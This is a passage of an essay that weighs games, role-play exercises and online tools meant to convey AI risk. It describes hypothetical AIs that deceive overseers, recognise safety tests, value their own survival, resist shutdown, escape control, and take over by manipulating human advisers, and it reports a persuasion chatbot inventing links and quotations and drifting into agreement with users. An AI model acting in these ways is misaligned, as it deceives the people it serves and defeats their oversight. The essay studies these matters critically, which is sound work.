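Real safety research, however, can fail. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a test for deceptive behaviour, and its next model passes. The model may be honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. In the second case, the company is in more danger than before, because it now trusts a system it would otherwise have watched. A safety centre in the modification cannot give its owner this false confidence. Players learn to ask whether they have spent enough on safety, but they should also ask how anyone would know whether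 the spending had worked.

*AI Lab* improves on the simple purchase of alignment by adding "alignment decay", which means the player has to maintain alignment after buying it. Dana, the invented nurse, would understand this from her work, since a hospital that trained its staff in hygiene ten years ago cannot assume that its wards are clean today.

The Choice Before Us goes further by making danger depend on the kind of AI as well as the amount. One commenter on Shapiro's announcement particularly liked the small realisation that he had been unlocking A, G and I separately and boosting each to level up. The letters appear to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, the combination Aguirre warns against in his essay. Players of incremental games learn to buy every upgrade, so they can assemble the dangerous combination just by playing as usual.

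This is a better lesson than a price list for safety because it gives players a choice about what to build. However, it comes from a single comment by a reader of a forum where people discuss AI risk all the time. Another reader, after about a minute of play, expected to be confused and missed having the single clear goal that paperclips had provided. A newcomer might never connect the three upgrades with the essay's argument.

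### Whether anyone can stop

A player of the Civilization modification can ignore AI and try to win in another way, but the other civilisations' research centres still raise the counter. In the earlier example with five civilisations, a player who closed both of their research centres would delay the end from turn 80 to turn 100 and give up any chance of winning through AI. Preventing the end would still require a treaty or enough safety centres.

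The original game's rules make a permanent halt harder to imagine. In the 2018 MetaFilter discussion *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics*, a player pointed out that a civilisation in the game can never lose a technology, however many of its people die or however often its science city is hit by nuclear weapons. Another complained that Civilization treats history as a single path that every society must follow. When designers add superintelligence to the end of that path, it looks like the natural destination of progress, and players may not ask whether people could decide against building it.

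In Shapiro's game, a laboratory might not stop for two more reasons. At first, stopping would mean losing resources to its rival. Later, when the framework has removed the rival, stopping would deprive people of the medicines and other products they have come to rely on. The second reason brings the game closer to passive loss of control, since a hospital that had replaced its own laboratories with an AI service could hardly switch the service off as soon as it became suspicious.

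The framework works remarkably well in the game, since a company that cheats usually has to close. Real regulators would first need to notice the cheating, prove it and have the power to act. The rule also makes the rival the company likely to cheat, so players can support regulation without wondering what they would do if regulators caught them cheating.

A designer who wants players to consider stopping also has to work against the appeal of the genre. In *Making and Meeting Moloch*, the developer of Project Basilisk recalls conceiving the game "as a sermon" to make players wonder whether the numbers should rise at all, but says the idea "came into contact with reality and was found wanting". (Moloch is a nickname, common among people who worry about AI, for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants.)

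In *AI safety the hypothetical video game*, another developer describes a similar disappointment. After making four prototypes of a difficult strategy game about AI safety and finding none of them fun, the developer switched to an incremental game. These are only two accounts, but they help explain why management games so often reward careful building, since a player who stops building in an incremental game has nothing left to do.

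SirloinFarm describes the aim of Singularity Inc as completing a safe superintelligence. With that aim, a player who believes nobody should build a superintelligence yet has no obvious way to win. The Choice Before Us comes closer to giving that player a way to win, because its winning path leads to limited tools. The player still gets there by running a successful AI company.

### The case against the Cambridge modification

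Soon after the modification came out, CSER quoted Avin as saying that games are "an excellent way to deliver a complex message to a wide audience". Michael Cook, a researcher who built the game-designing AI system Angelina, replied with a blog post called "Scientific Victory", in which he argued that games do not always do this well. MetaFilter quotes the post at length.

Cook objects that the takeover always happens unless players prevent it, so they never experience it as something that only might happen. He is right, and players can't learn from a fixed limit of 800 whether the real chance of catastrophe is 50% or one in a million. From this he concludes that the modification presents AI as fundamentally unsafe and any experiment with it as a route to the end of civilisation. That conclusion is too strong, because a civilisation with enough safety centres can do a great deal of AI research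 and win.

But designers have a good reason to make the disaster certain. If it had a 5% chance of happening in each game, someone who played three times would have an 86% chance of never seeing it. One MetaFilter commenter doubted that anyone could build a sensible game around an event that took 10,000 plays to appear, and suspected that merely talking about a very rare event leads people to overestimate it. A designer could keep the certain disaster and explain in the text that experts disagree about its likelihood, but this would only help players who read it.

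Cook also worried that Cambridge's name made the project appear academically endorsed, and that players might therefore take its simplifications for research findings. He would have worried less about a hobbyist's spare-time project. The same concern applies to *AI Lab*, whose page describes its maker as a professor with more than 50 publications in the field. Researchers could test for this effect by giving two groups the same game, with the university's name on only one version, and comparing what the players believed afterwards.

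His third objection is that the modification advertises the people who made it. Players save the world by building safety laboratories, which Cook assumes are modelled on the Cambridge centre. Rock Paper Shotgun quotes him as saying the modification feels "more like a branding activity for the lab" than an effort to raise public awareness. The reviewer agrees that the centre could gain from exaggerating the threat, at least until the public stopped trusting it for doing so.

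Researchers who believe that safety research would help have good reason both to do it and to put it in a game, so a conflict of interest does not make the rule wrong. But safety centres succeed in the game because the people who wrote the rules decided that they would, so their success is no evidence that such centres work. The Choice Before Us has the same weakness. The organisers of Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* wanted entries that spread the essay's ideas, and players win Shapiro's game by following one of the essay's recommendations.

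Cook also disliked what he saw as the modification's message that technology should be humanity's "slave". Some MetaFilter commenters took up the point and argued that granting rights to a thinking machine might protect people better than restraining it. One described Stellaris, a strategy game set in space, where an empire that relies on artificial beings but denies them citizenship can provoke a machine uprising. Players of Stellaris could learn that mistreatment causes rebellion, while players of the Cambridge modification learn that neglected research does. Each game's rules assume its own theory, so playing them can't show which theory is right.

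The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus that doom is the default outcome, but he does not think the modification exaggerates. He worries that it explains so little that players may dismiss the whole subject, and he would have liked an AI adviser to appear at the relevant moments and give the arguments. He discovered only after finishing that the game's built-in encyclopedia already contained detailed explanations. Most other players probably missed them, since even a reviewer who set out to judge the modification as education nearly did.

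Avin had several aims, and they do not all call for the same game. He told The Verge that the centre wanted to interest people with the right skills, get more people to care about AI safety, and test its own ideas. According to MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, he also wanted to see how players would respond when they made the decisions themselves. A game could succeed in recruiting a few future researchers while leaving the general public confused, and an encyclopedia that only curious players open might be enough for that recruitment.

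He knew that the modification might feed fears about AI, but argued that players would also see the tools they had for reducing the risk. Players can indeed build safety centres, pay city states and sign treaties. But these tools also made the game very comfortable for the Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer, who waited for the safety centres and never felt threatened. According to the abstract of Avin's talk, a closed group of testers had mixed responses, and some features of the subject suit a video game while others are hard to make concrete.

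*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin's survey of ways to imagine what AI might bring, classes the modification as interactive fiction. Avin values such works for giving the audience an active part and, in games with many interlocking systems, an enormous number of combinations to explore. He also thinks they share other fiction's faults, including a lack of realism and a pull towards extremes, and that small budgets limit what they can represent. Players can explore only the futures that a designer has allowed for. Avin saw an unmet need for realistic role-play in which experts and other people could work out a future together. He has since written about Intelligence Rising, where a player's rivals are people who can break promises or change their minds in ways that no designer had to program.

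## What facilitators and players report from tabletop exercises

Avin got the idea for Intelligence Rising in 2017, when he visited Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The game "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. He then began running his own role-plays. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events by 2020, with 3 to 70 players.

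The early games had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and could try anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. The designers told players to be realistic but not too cautious: about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. In one game, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 their world had 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income that kept most people content, a Chinese city about to open on Mars, and an AGI that sources were between 25% and 75% confident was safe.

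These games varied so much that the designers found few patterns in them. The designers then wrote fixed roles and rules, which made sessions more consistent and let less expert facilitators run them.

### How a session runs

A standard session of Intelligence Rising has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Teams play governments and technology companies. In the 2020 version, eight players worked in pairs as the president and defence minister of China, their American counterparts, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Players received written sheets describing their characters and organisations.

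Each round represents two years, and most games cover ten to fourteen years, or five to seven rounds. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The facilitator describes the state of the world, including the results of the previous round.
2. The teams negotiate. Governments can discuss treaties, and companies can offer to share research or ask a government for help.
3. Each team decides on its actions, which may be open or secret. A government might announce a new tax on technology companies while secretly spying on one of them.
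4. The teams assign their "talent", meaning their AI researchers, to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which early discoveries unlock later ones. Some discoveries lead to products that earn money, and others to weapons or more general AI.
5. The facilitator settles the outcomes, often by rolling dice, and tells everyone what their characters would know.

A team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. If a project needs at least one six to succeed, one unit of talent gives it a 17% chance, four units give it 52%, and eight give it 77%. Poaching a rival's researchers is attractive because it raises a team's own chances and lowers the rival's. Since teams can do research in secret, nobody can be sure how close a rival is to succeeding.

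Dice settle some outcomes, but when a player proposes something the rules don't cover, such as founding a new international organisation, the facilitator has to judge whether it would work. The facilitator also tracks "world chaos", a measure of global instability that includes the harm AI does by distracting governments from problems such as inequality and climate change.

In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what was kept secret during the game. Players discuss how well they met their characters' goals, what surprised them, and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues consider this essential, partly because players can correct the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. They also tell players in every debrief that the game assumes rapid progress in AI, about which experts disagree.

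### A treaty that failed

Accounts of one online game describe the experience of its players, who came from an AI safety research programme and played the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent.

The American team wanted an agreement to halt most research into more capable AI. Each government would police its own company, and everyone would share safety research. The teams reached a deal after several rounds, but it did not bind the companies that the facilitator controlled, and these continued their research. Meanwhile, China used secret actions to build up its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A team would win if it stayed three points ahead of all the others in one kind of power for a full round.

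To stop China from winning, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's breach of the treaty. They expected the company to develop cyber weapons, but it openly took a step towards AGI instead. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, leaving the company with one unit of talent and therefore only one die to roll, and the roll failed. The United States responded with nuclear weapons, but China still won. After years of testing, China built an advanced AI, and a roll of a ten-sided die determined that it was safe.

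One of the American players had about two minutes to respond to Alphabet's move, and he panicked. He broke a treaty under pressure, an experience he could hardly have got from reading an essay about how treaties fail. He wrote afterwards that he had never before felt in his gut how a mistake made in minutes could end in disaster. It also unnerved him that he had been willing to gamble with the whole world, even though another team winning would have been better than everyone losing.

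The game's turning point, however, was partly an accident. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. The facilitator later said that the open breach of the treaty was one of the less realistic parts of the game, and that if the move hadn't surprised him, he would have rolled dice to decide whether Alphabet could hide its work.

### Patterns across 43 games

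Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on the reflections of facilitators who had overseen 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, over four years. They asked which strategies and decisions recurred, what these suggested about AI development, and where the game had succeeded in exposing players to the difficulties of governing AI.

The facilitators reported that races between teams tended to make the world less stable, and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached agreements but struggled to keep them. Companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Nearly all of this happened in the game where the treaty failed.

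Avin and colleagues had noticed some of the same patterns by 2020. In almost every game, teams spent as much as they could on more advanced AI, even when they did not know how they would use it and earlier advances had already caused trouble. Teams reached safety agreements more easily when players started early, were inclined to cooperate, or saw a common threat, such as an unsafe system nearing completion. Players with too many projects to choose from often picked one at random or settled for the first that seemed good enough. The designers accepted that their rules were partly responsible for this, but suspected that real decision-makers would also struggle if AI progress sped up.

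Facilitators are well placed to notice such things because they know about the secret actions and have seen many groups face the same decisions. But some also designed the game, and all of them helped decide what happened in it. A facilitator who believes that treaties are fragile may rule that a doubtful treaty has collapsed, then remember the game as evidence for that belief. Dramatic games are also easier to remember than dull ones. A stronger study would have outside observers count events such as broken agreements, using definitions written before the games began.

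### Who was at the table

These were unusual players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge, according to an earlier preprint of the study (Gruetzemacher and Avin, 2024). All the conference games took place at events for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and that includes many people who worry about AI.

The study therefore provides very little evidence about the public. A nurse like Dana might not know what the head of an AI laboratory does all day, let alone what one would want from the Chinese government. Avin and colleagues found that players' knowledge of their roles varied greatly, and that everyone got more from the game when players already knew something about AI and how people make decisions about it. The 43 games do not show whether Dana would learn more than an expert, because she has more to learn,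 or spend four hours confused.

Who plays can also affect the outcome. In the game with the failed treaty, the person playing China had guessed that the others would be kind people who wanted AI to turn out safely, even while playing hard-nosed politicians. He chose a ruthless strategy to exploit this, partly to teach them not to trust ruthless partners. A group of military officers or sales managers might have been more suspicious of him from the start.

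Most players of the early games said they would like to play again. CSER says the organisers also survey players before and after sessions. It says one of the game's purposes is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to students and to policy teams in government and business.

### Playing the AI in AI 2027

In Intelligence Rising, AI starts as a tool that teams develop, and most players represent people. In the exercise based on the AI 2027 scenario, one player plays the AI. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, says in *About Us* that it has run the exercise more than 30 times. The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

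The game opens in April 2027 on the scenario's timeline. An American company has built an AI that writes software better than any person, and China has stolen a copy. Both sides are using their systems to speed up AI research. The organisers start here because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction, and because they expect governments to start considering extreme measures soon afterwards.

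Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in one session. About a dozen people took part. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable, including at training its own successors.

Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. His character was supposed to choose its own survival over the good of humanity if the two conflicted, though it was not evil. The dice represent the view, which Adler shares, that good values would be a matter of luck because nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the values their makers want.

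Rolling dice for the AI's values makes the game fairer than one in which the AI is always a villain. A group that plays twice may get a well-meaning AI the first time and a treacherous one the second, and the other players have to work out which they are dealing with. But the designers still choose what the dice can produce. If four of the six faces gave the AI dangerous values, two-thirds of games would begin with a dangerous AI, and that fraction would reflect only the designers' opinion. The dice also leave out the argument for why an AI would resist shutdown. Lantz's paperclip maker protects itself to make more paperclips, while Adler's AI protects itself because the dice made survival one of its values. Neither game shows why training would produce such an AI.

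Adler also thought that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. An exercise could therefore understate the danger. It could equally overstate it, because a facilitator who knows that the AI is supposed to be brilliant may let an ordinary plan succeed.

Adler published "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk" in *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025. He valued the chance to see what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. His report is good evidence that role-play can affect even someone who has worked on the subject for years, but weaker evidence that it persuades sceptics, since he already believed the main premise before he played.

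Players in the same exercise may draw different lessons from it. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and others in which people who received the same briefing interpreted it differently depending on the role they had to play. A player who spends an afternoon looking for ways to deceive the president may leave more worried about deception, while the person playing the president may leave more worried about China.

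### The same exercise with a different hero

Another player took part in two variants of the AI Futures Project's exercise. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent country, while the American companies and the other players behaved roughly as the organisers expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

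The player explained that the United States had more bargaining power because it had more computing power and more influence over other countries. If talks failed, the United States would probably win the race, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was willing to take the risk. Even Brazil, one of China's trading partners, was afraid to support the Chinese proposal.

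This argument is useful, and a reader can check it without having played. If it is right, a country that wants a pause needs computing power and allies as well as good intentions. But two games are not enough to establish it. The AI's goals were drawn at random, so they may have differed between the games. The player who represented China may also have missed opportunities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought China could have been bolder in seeking an early deal, and wanted to try again. China also had little time, because the exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence.

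In the second game, the AIs gained power mainly by persuading people. Once the AIs were capable enough, everyone important had to have an AI adviser, and the AIs used quarrels between humans to advance their own goals. The companies missed the problem because they tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs avoided. The player was not sure that real AI systems would be so persuasive. If a facilitator had decided that presidents usually ignore their AI advisers, the humans might have won, even with the same players making the same choices.

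A commenter questioned another premise of the exercise, which he thought had reduced the number of AI systems with separate goals to a handful. He expected thousands or millions of them, because companies give the same model different instructions. Someone familiar with the game replied that it had included many groups of AIs, but that the five largest controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Playing the game again would not settle this disagreement about the future of the AI industry.

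The results of these exercises are therefore not forecasts. AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with superintelligence, that every run includes cyberattacks, and that a few escalate into a third world war. But all of the more than 30 exercises started with two rival powers and a stolen AI, conditions that make cyberattacks likely. The exercises also don't independently confirm the AI 2027 scenario, because the scenario drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises and the current exercise takes its starting point from it.

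Some evidence supports using role-play to predict events. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong on how conflicts turn out. Both experts and novices made poor predictions when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, but groups who acted out the conflict came much closer to the decisions people actually made. Those groups worked from an accurate description of a real dispute, whereas the designers of an AI exercise have to guess what the technology can do, what goals it has and who controls it. Role-play may help predict how people would negotiate in a given situation, but it cannot predict whether that situation will arise.

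### Exercises for officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour role-play exercises run by RAND, an American policy research organisation. In each, 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, act as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario that RAND ran four times, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and officials learn about a week later that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible.

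The players are all on the same side, so the exercise has no race to win, and the AI's escape is built into the scenario. Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to know what officials would need in such a crisis. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they needed a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also asked for backup communications and a plan to find and shut down infected systems. These results are useful even if the attack is unlikely, because the exercise can reveal gaps in preparation, though it doesn't show that an attack will happen.

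### Whether the race comes from the players or the rules

When players of Intelligence Rising see companies race, this comes at least partly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and Avin connect each recurring pattern in the game to one of its features, and they say the designers built in a tendency for companies to race ahead unless governments act. The design is therefore relevant to the claim, often made by supporters of role-play, that it teaches race dynamics.

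A single number in a game's design can change what players conclude from it. Suppose the teams agree to stop, but in each round the companies that nobody is playing have a 20% chance of building a dangerous AI. Over six rounds, the chance that one appears is 74%, so the teams will probably conclude that stopping is useless. If the designers had chosen 2% instead, the chance would be 11%, and the same treaty would look like a success even though the players had made the same decisions.

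Other rules also push players towards a race. An American player in the game with the failed treaty complained that either one team won or everyone lost, and he wanted a version in which all the teams could win together. He had worked for cooperation early on because he liked the idea, though the rules didn't reward it. A designer could test each of three patterns by changing the rule that encourages it and seeing whether players still behaved the same way.

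| What players did | Rule that encouraged it | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept developing more advanced AI | Teams could use talent only for research and products | Give teams other valuable uses for talent |
| Broke their own treaty | Companies outside the treaty kept advancing | Make those companies obey the treaty in half of the games |
| Sought a decisive lead over the others | A three-point lead for one round won the game | Let all the teams win together |

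If researchers randomly assigned groups to the different versions and treaties collapsed equally often in all of them, the rules that differed between them would probably not be the cause, though who was playing might be. The two variants of the AI 2027 exercise resemble such a test. The result changed completely when a different country was the cautious one, but too many other things may also have changed to attribute the result to that.

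The designers can reasonably reply that they put competition in the rules because they think real companies and countries compete, and that pilots learn from flight simulators even though programmers put the gravity in. The comparison is fair for teaching, since someone who has broken a treaty to stop a rival from winning probably understands race dynamics better than someone who has read a definition. But nobody can check Intelligence Rising against a real race to superintelligence, as engineers can check a flight simulator against a real aircraft and correct it. Players can learn from the game how a race would work, but they would have to look at what real companies are doing to find out whether those companies are in one.

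The most informative moments in an exercise may be choices that the rules didn't require. The players representing the United States could have responded to China's growing power by threatening sanctions or accepting defeat, but they let their own company cheat on the treaty they had designed. That shows only what a few people did in one afternoon, but players could ask in the debrief whether a real government would be tempted to do the same, and what would stop it.

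### Playing without a facilitator

Most of these exercises were not made for the public. CSER lists five versions of Intelligence Rising for different audiences: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game and two free-form role-plays, one of them for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The board game looks best suited to people with no background in AI. In 2020, Avin and colleagues hoped to develop a digital version that could reach wider audiences, including young people.

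A facilitator who runs four-hour sessions for twelve people would need more than 8,000 of them to reach 100,000 players. A board game or a website needs no facilitator and can reach people who would never be invited to a policy workshop.

But many of the best features of role-play depend on a facilitator. A board game has no one to rule on a treaty its designer never imagined, or to tell Dana what the head of an AI laboratory does. If she misunderstood the rule about secret research, as Alphabet's player did, nobody would notice until the game was over, and perhaps not even then.

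The debrief is the hardest part of a facilitated exercise to replace. Without it, nobody tells the players that experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, or asks them which events they found unrealistic. A designer could print discussion questions on a card, but players may not want to discuss them after a four-hour game. However, a game without a facilitator gives every group the same rules, which critics can read, while a facilitator's assumptions may go unnoticed by everyone at the table, including the facilitator.

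## What user numbers and self-ratings show

Makers of free online games and web pages can count their users, sometimes in the hundreds of thousands, and ask some of them for a rating. They learn far less about each user than a facilitator who asks a dozen players about a session. But these figures cost almost nothing to collect, and for many tools they are the only published evidence.

### Players and visitors

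Lantz's Universal Paperclips had around 450,000 players at launch, most of whom finished it, according to a Wired report cited in *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018). By spring 2018 its developer put the total at about 1.2 million.

The claim about finishing matters more than either total. The AI betrays its supervisors well into the game and dismantles itself only at the end, so a player who left after a thousand clips would have learned mostly about pricing. If more than half of the first 450,000 players finished, more than 225,000 people followed the paperclip argument to its conclusion. Few free games keep such a large share of their players. *Making and Meeting Moloch* reports that in the first rounds of feedback on Project Basilisk, nearly two-thirds of those who started the game left within five minutes.

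Even so, finishing a game shows only that the player saw its argument. Cow Clicker was also popular, but many of its players didn't realise it was satire. The totals may also be too high, because web counters usually recognise browsers rather than people. Someone who started on a phone and began again on a laptop could be counted twice.

The AI 2027 scenario reached a similar number of people much faster. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a blog post about the scenario's reception, almost a million people visited the web page in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with two of the project's members on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The post has no figures for how many visitors reached either of the scenario's two endings.

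An outside estimate suggests that most visitors did not read the whole scenario, at least in October 2025. Similarweb (2025), which estimates web traffic, put the average visit to the site that month at 2 minutes and 45 seconds. That is enough time to read about 700 words at 250 words a minute, a small part of the scenario. About 49% of visits ended after a single page.

A short average visit is compatible with a small group of very serious readers. If 97 of every 100 visitors stayed for one minute and the other three read for an hour, the average would be 2 minutes and 46 seconds. And if someone spent that hour on one long page before leaving, their visit could be counted as a single-page visit, just like one that lasted ten seconds.

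The scenario's makers do not expect public attention to make AI a political priority easily. They predict that only 4% of people will name AI when Gallup, the polling company, asks Americans in 2027 about the country's most important problem, even though AI systems in the scenario can hack on their own by then. The AI Futures Project notes that it is hard to raise a problem's score in this poll even when the problem worries many people, and that climate change had scored 1% the month before. A tool could therefore reach a million people and worry many of them without visibly affecting the results of such a poll.

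### What explainers add to an article

Public traffic figures are hard to find for most interactive explainers, so the main argument for them is what they let a reader do.

*Map of AI Futures* is a flowchart in which the reader sets the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and sees the resulting chances of good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes. Suppose Dana, the invented nurse, tried a simplified version. She puts the chance that people build a superintelligence this century at 80%, the chance that it would be misaligned at 25%, and the chance that nobody could then correct it at 20%. The product is 4%. If she raises the last figure to 90%, the total rises to 18%. This shows her that her low estimate depends on her confidence that people would catch the problem in time, so she should read more about that premise. An article could print the same calculation, but only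 with numbers its author chose.

Whoever designs a flowchart chooses its questions, and that choice can affect the result more than the user's answers do. A user who gives each step an 80% chance gets a 51% chance of catastrophe if it requires three steps, and 11% if it requires ten. The maker of *Map of AI Futures* calls it a conversation starter and invites people to copy the site and redraw the chart, though few casual visitors are likely to do so.

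AI Digest, a site run by the charity Sage, offers demonstrations of what current AI models can do. Its makers argue that reading reports "isn't a substitute for exploring actual AI interactions". Visitors to a demonstration can try requests that its maker never thought of, instead of trusting an article's author to choose the examples. They may also conclude too much from one lucky or unlucky result.

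Tomorrow's AI (August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*) presents 13 interactive scenarios, some hopeful and some not. Readers can compare several futures, whereas a single story may leave them thinking only one is possible.

In 2024, Nicky Case, who made the popular online game *The Evolution of Trust*, published the first part of *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, a three-part series. It mixes text with comics, clickable notes, and flashcards for reviewing each section. One forum reader liked the experiment but guessed that few people would use the flashcards, since most come to such a series to judge an argument rather than to memorise terms. Case could test this guess by counting how many readers open more than one card.

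The same reader found a mistake that page views would not have revealed. The series implied that AI had only recently overtaken people at recognising images, but by one common measure AI beat a trained human labeller in 2015.

The Inclusive AI Project plans to test whether interaction itself makes a difference by comparing its interactive film with a standard AI safety video on recall, attitudes and action. Viewers of the film play the head of an American AI company and decide whether to race towards superintelligence or slow down. Racing leads to a dystopia, and slowing down leads to a flourishing world. Viewers then choose what to do in real life and get a suggestion that matches their position.

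Comparing the film with the video would show which works better, but not whether interactivity made the difference, because the two will also differ in plot and style. A better test of interactivity would be to let some viewers make the choice and show others the same film with the choice already made.

### A chatbot that answers objections

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, an American non-profit, has published more than most makers of such tools about how people respond to its work. Its main tool is a chatbot for people who doubt that AI could kill everyone. Visitors give their age and profession, and either type a question or counterargument or pick one from a list. The chatbot tries to tailor its answer to them.

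Mikhail Samin, who runs the fund, modelled the chatbot on his own conversations with people from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. Samin (2025) explains in *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* that a person's questions usually show what information they lack, and he supplies only that. ("Pilling" is internet slang for converting someone to a view.) The chatbot uses a language model with about 290,000 tokens (roughly 200,000 words) of material on AI safety, according to the fund's page on Manifund, a website where donors finance charitable projects.

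Unlike a fixed page, this design lets a reader who thinks a dangerous AI could simply be unplugged get an answer to that objection without first reading answers to nine others. But in the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, one user complained of getting a wall of text in reply to one short question. Samin said his team had not worked out how to make the answers short and still valid.

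Another user told the chatbot that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded, and should stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince him that all six were loaded. He already accepted a risk of more than 80% and the conclusion the fund wants people to draw, so there was little left to persuade him of except that catastrophe was certain, which few experts claim.

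Accuracy is also a problem. AI Safety Info, another project, runs a chatbot that looks up answers written by people and links to its sources. Samin says his own chatbot handles unusual questions better because he built it to argue well, not to cite sources. When one critic asked Samin's chatbot about expert opinion, it gave dead links, along with a survey figure of 69% and a quotation that the critic could not find in the paper it named. Samin replied that the page warns about invented links, and that the chatbot had also told this critic that surveys don't show most researchers expecting extinction. He added that conversations rarely depend on surveys.

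He shares the chatbot's instructions only with a few organisations he trusts, because someone could change them to argue for a falsehood. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from reading the chatbot's assumptions as they can read the rules of a game. They have to judge it by its answers, about a third of which Samin considers "basically perfect".

### Twenty-four ratings

After a message, the chatbot asks the user how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". On 5 October 2025, Samin reported 24 ratings with a mean of 4.46 and a median of 5. An early copy of his announcement was titled *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*. The AI Safety and Governance Fund shows the same mean and median on its website, where the scale runs from 0 to 10. It presents them under the words "This approach works" and concludes that users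 moved, on average, "nearly halfway toward having their minds completely changed".

An average cannot support that reading. Two zeros, three fours and nineteen fives would produce the published mean and median, but so would nine zeros, six fives, four eights and five nines. In the first case, nobody rated the chatbot above the middle of the scale, while in the second it made a strong impression on nine users and none on nine others. The fund could resolve this by publishing all 24 ratings.

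The scale also starts by measuring helpfulness and ends by measuring persuasion, so a user who found the answer extremely clear but still disagreed with it has no obvious number to choose. Dana might give the answer a 5 because it corrected her idea that an AI would "want to live", even though her estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. People also tend to pick 5 when a question doesn't quite fit.

Nobody recorded what users believed beforehand, so a change of mind could mean going from a 1% chance of catastrophe to 2%, or from 10% to 60%. It could also mean becoming less worried, since the scale doesn't measure the direction of the change. Samin says that in long conversations the chatbot sometimes starts agreeing with the user, a common fault of language models. A sceptic who had brought the chatbot to agree with them might well find it helpful.

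Samin pointed out in his replies on the forums that the top of the scale does mention a change of mind, and that some users describe one in the comment box. Those comments are better evidence than the scores, because a comment that names the argument that moved the user is hard to misread. But they come only from users who chose to write, who may not be typical.

People who answer the question may be unusual, and Samin has said that this worries him more than the wording. He has not said how many people saw the question. If 240 did, and the 216 who ignored it would each have given the chatbot a 1, the average across all 240 would be 1.3. The 24 ratings may also come from fewer than 24 people, because the question can appear more than once in a conversation.

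Some of the zeros, on the other hand, make the chatbot look worse than it is. One user who gave a zero explained in a comment that they were already convinced. Samin later wrote that most of the zeros seemed to come from people who were already convinced or from effective altruists, and that ratings from visitors who arrived through the fund's advertisements had the same median but a noticeably higher mean. Removing four zeros, for example, would raise the mean from 4.46 to 5.35.

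But the same reasoning applies to high scores. Samin was suspicious of positive ratings from a couple of AI safety researchers, who had presumably not changed their minds either. Dropping the zeros of people who already agreed while keeping their high scores would bias the result upwards. The average also fell after he posted the same chatbot on a forum for effective altruists, so the score depends heavily on which audience sees the link.

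At least twelve of the 24 ratings were 5 or higher, so some users got something out of the conversation. That is not enough to support the claim on the fund's website that "People are convinced."

The sample is also too small for Samin's purpose. He collects users' ages and professions to learn which arguments work for which narrow groups, and then combine what works. One user disliked having to give these details before getting an answer. Even if everyone gave them, 24 ratings spread over six professions would average four people per profession.

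### What a click measures

The fund supports its claim with figures from its Reddit advertisements. According to Manifund, 3% to 5% of people who see one click on it, about ten times Reddit's benchmark for its best advertisements. About 75% of votes on them are upvotes, whereas most advertisements on Reddit get more downvotes than upvotes. Each click costs about ten cents, and 5% to 6% of those who click then press the share button.

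These numbers are useful for a campaign with little money. At a 5% click rate, an advertisement shown to 100,000 people would bring 5,000 visitors for about $500, and at least 250 of them would press "share". The numbers also show that a message about human extinction can attract strangers who were not looking for it and doesn't annoy most of those who vote.

Click rates can't show that the chatbot persuades anyone, because people click before they have used it. They may click out of worry, curiosity, or a wish to see how silly the argument is. Choosing advertisements by click rate is also risky for a group that cares about accuracy. If "AI could kill your family by 2030" drew twice as many clicks as "Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction", the first would win whether or not it was true.

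Samin chose Reddit partly because users can downvote an advertisement and comment on it, so he hears from people who dislike the message. His team had also tried Twitter, where they ran nonsensical advertisements to see how much of the response was noise. The same test would work on the chatbot. If a deliberately empty answer also scored 4 out of 10, a score of 4.46 would mean very little.

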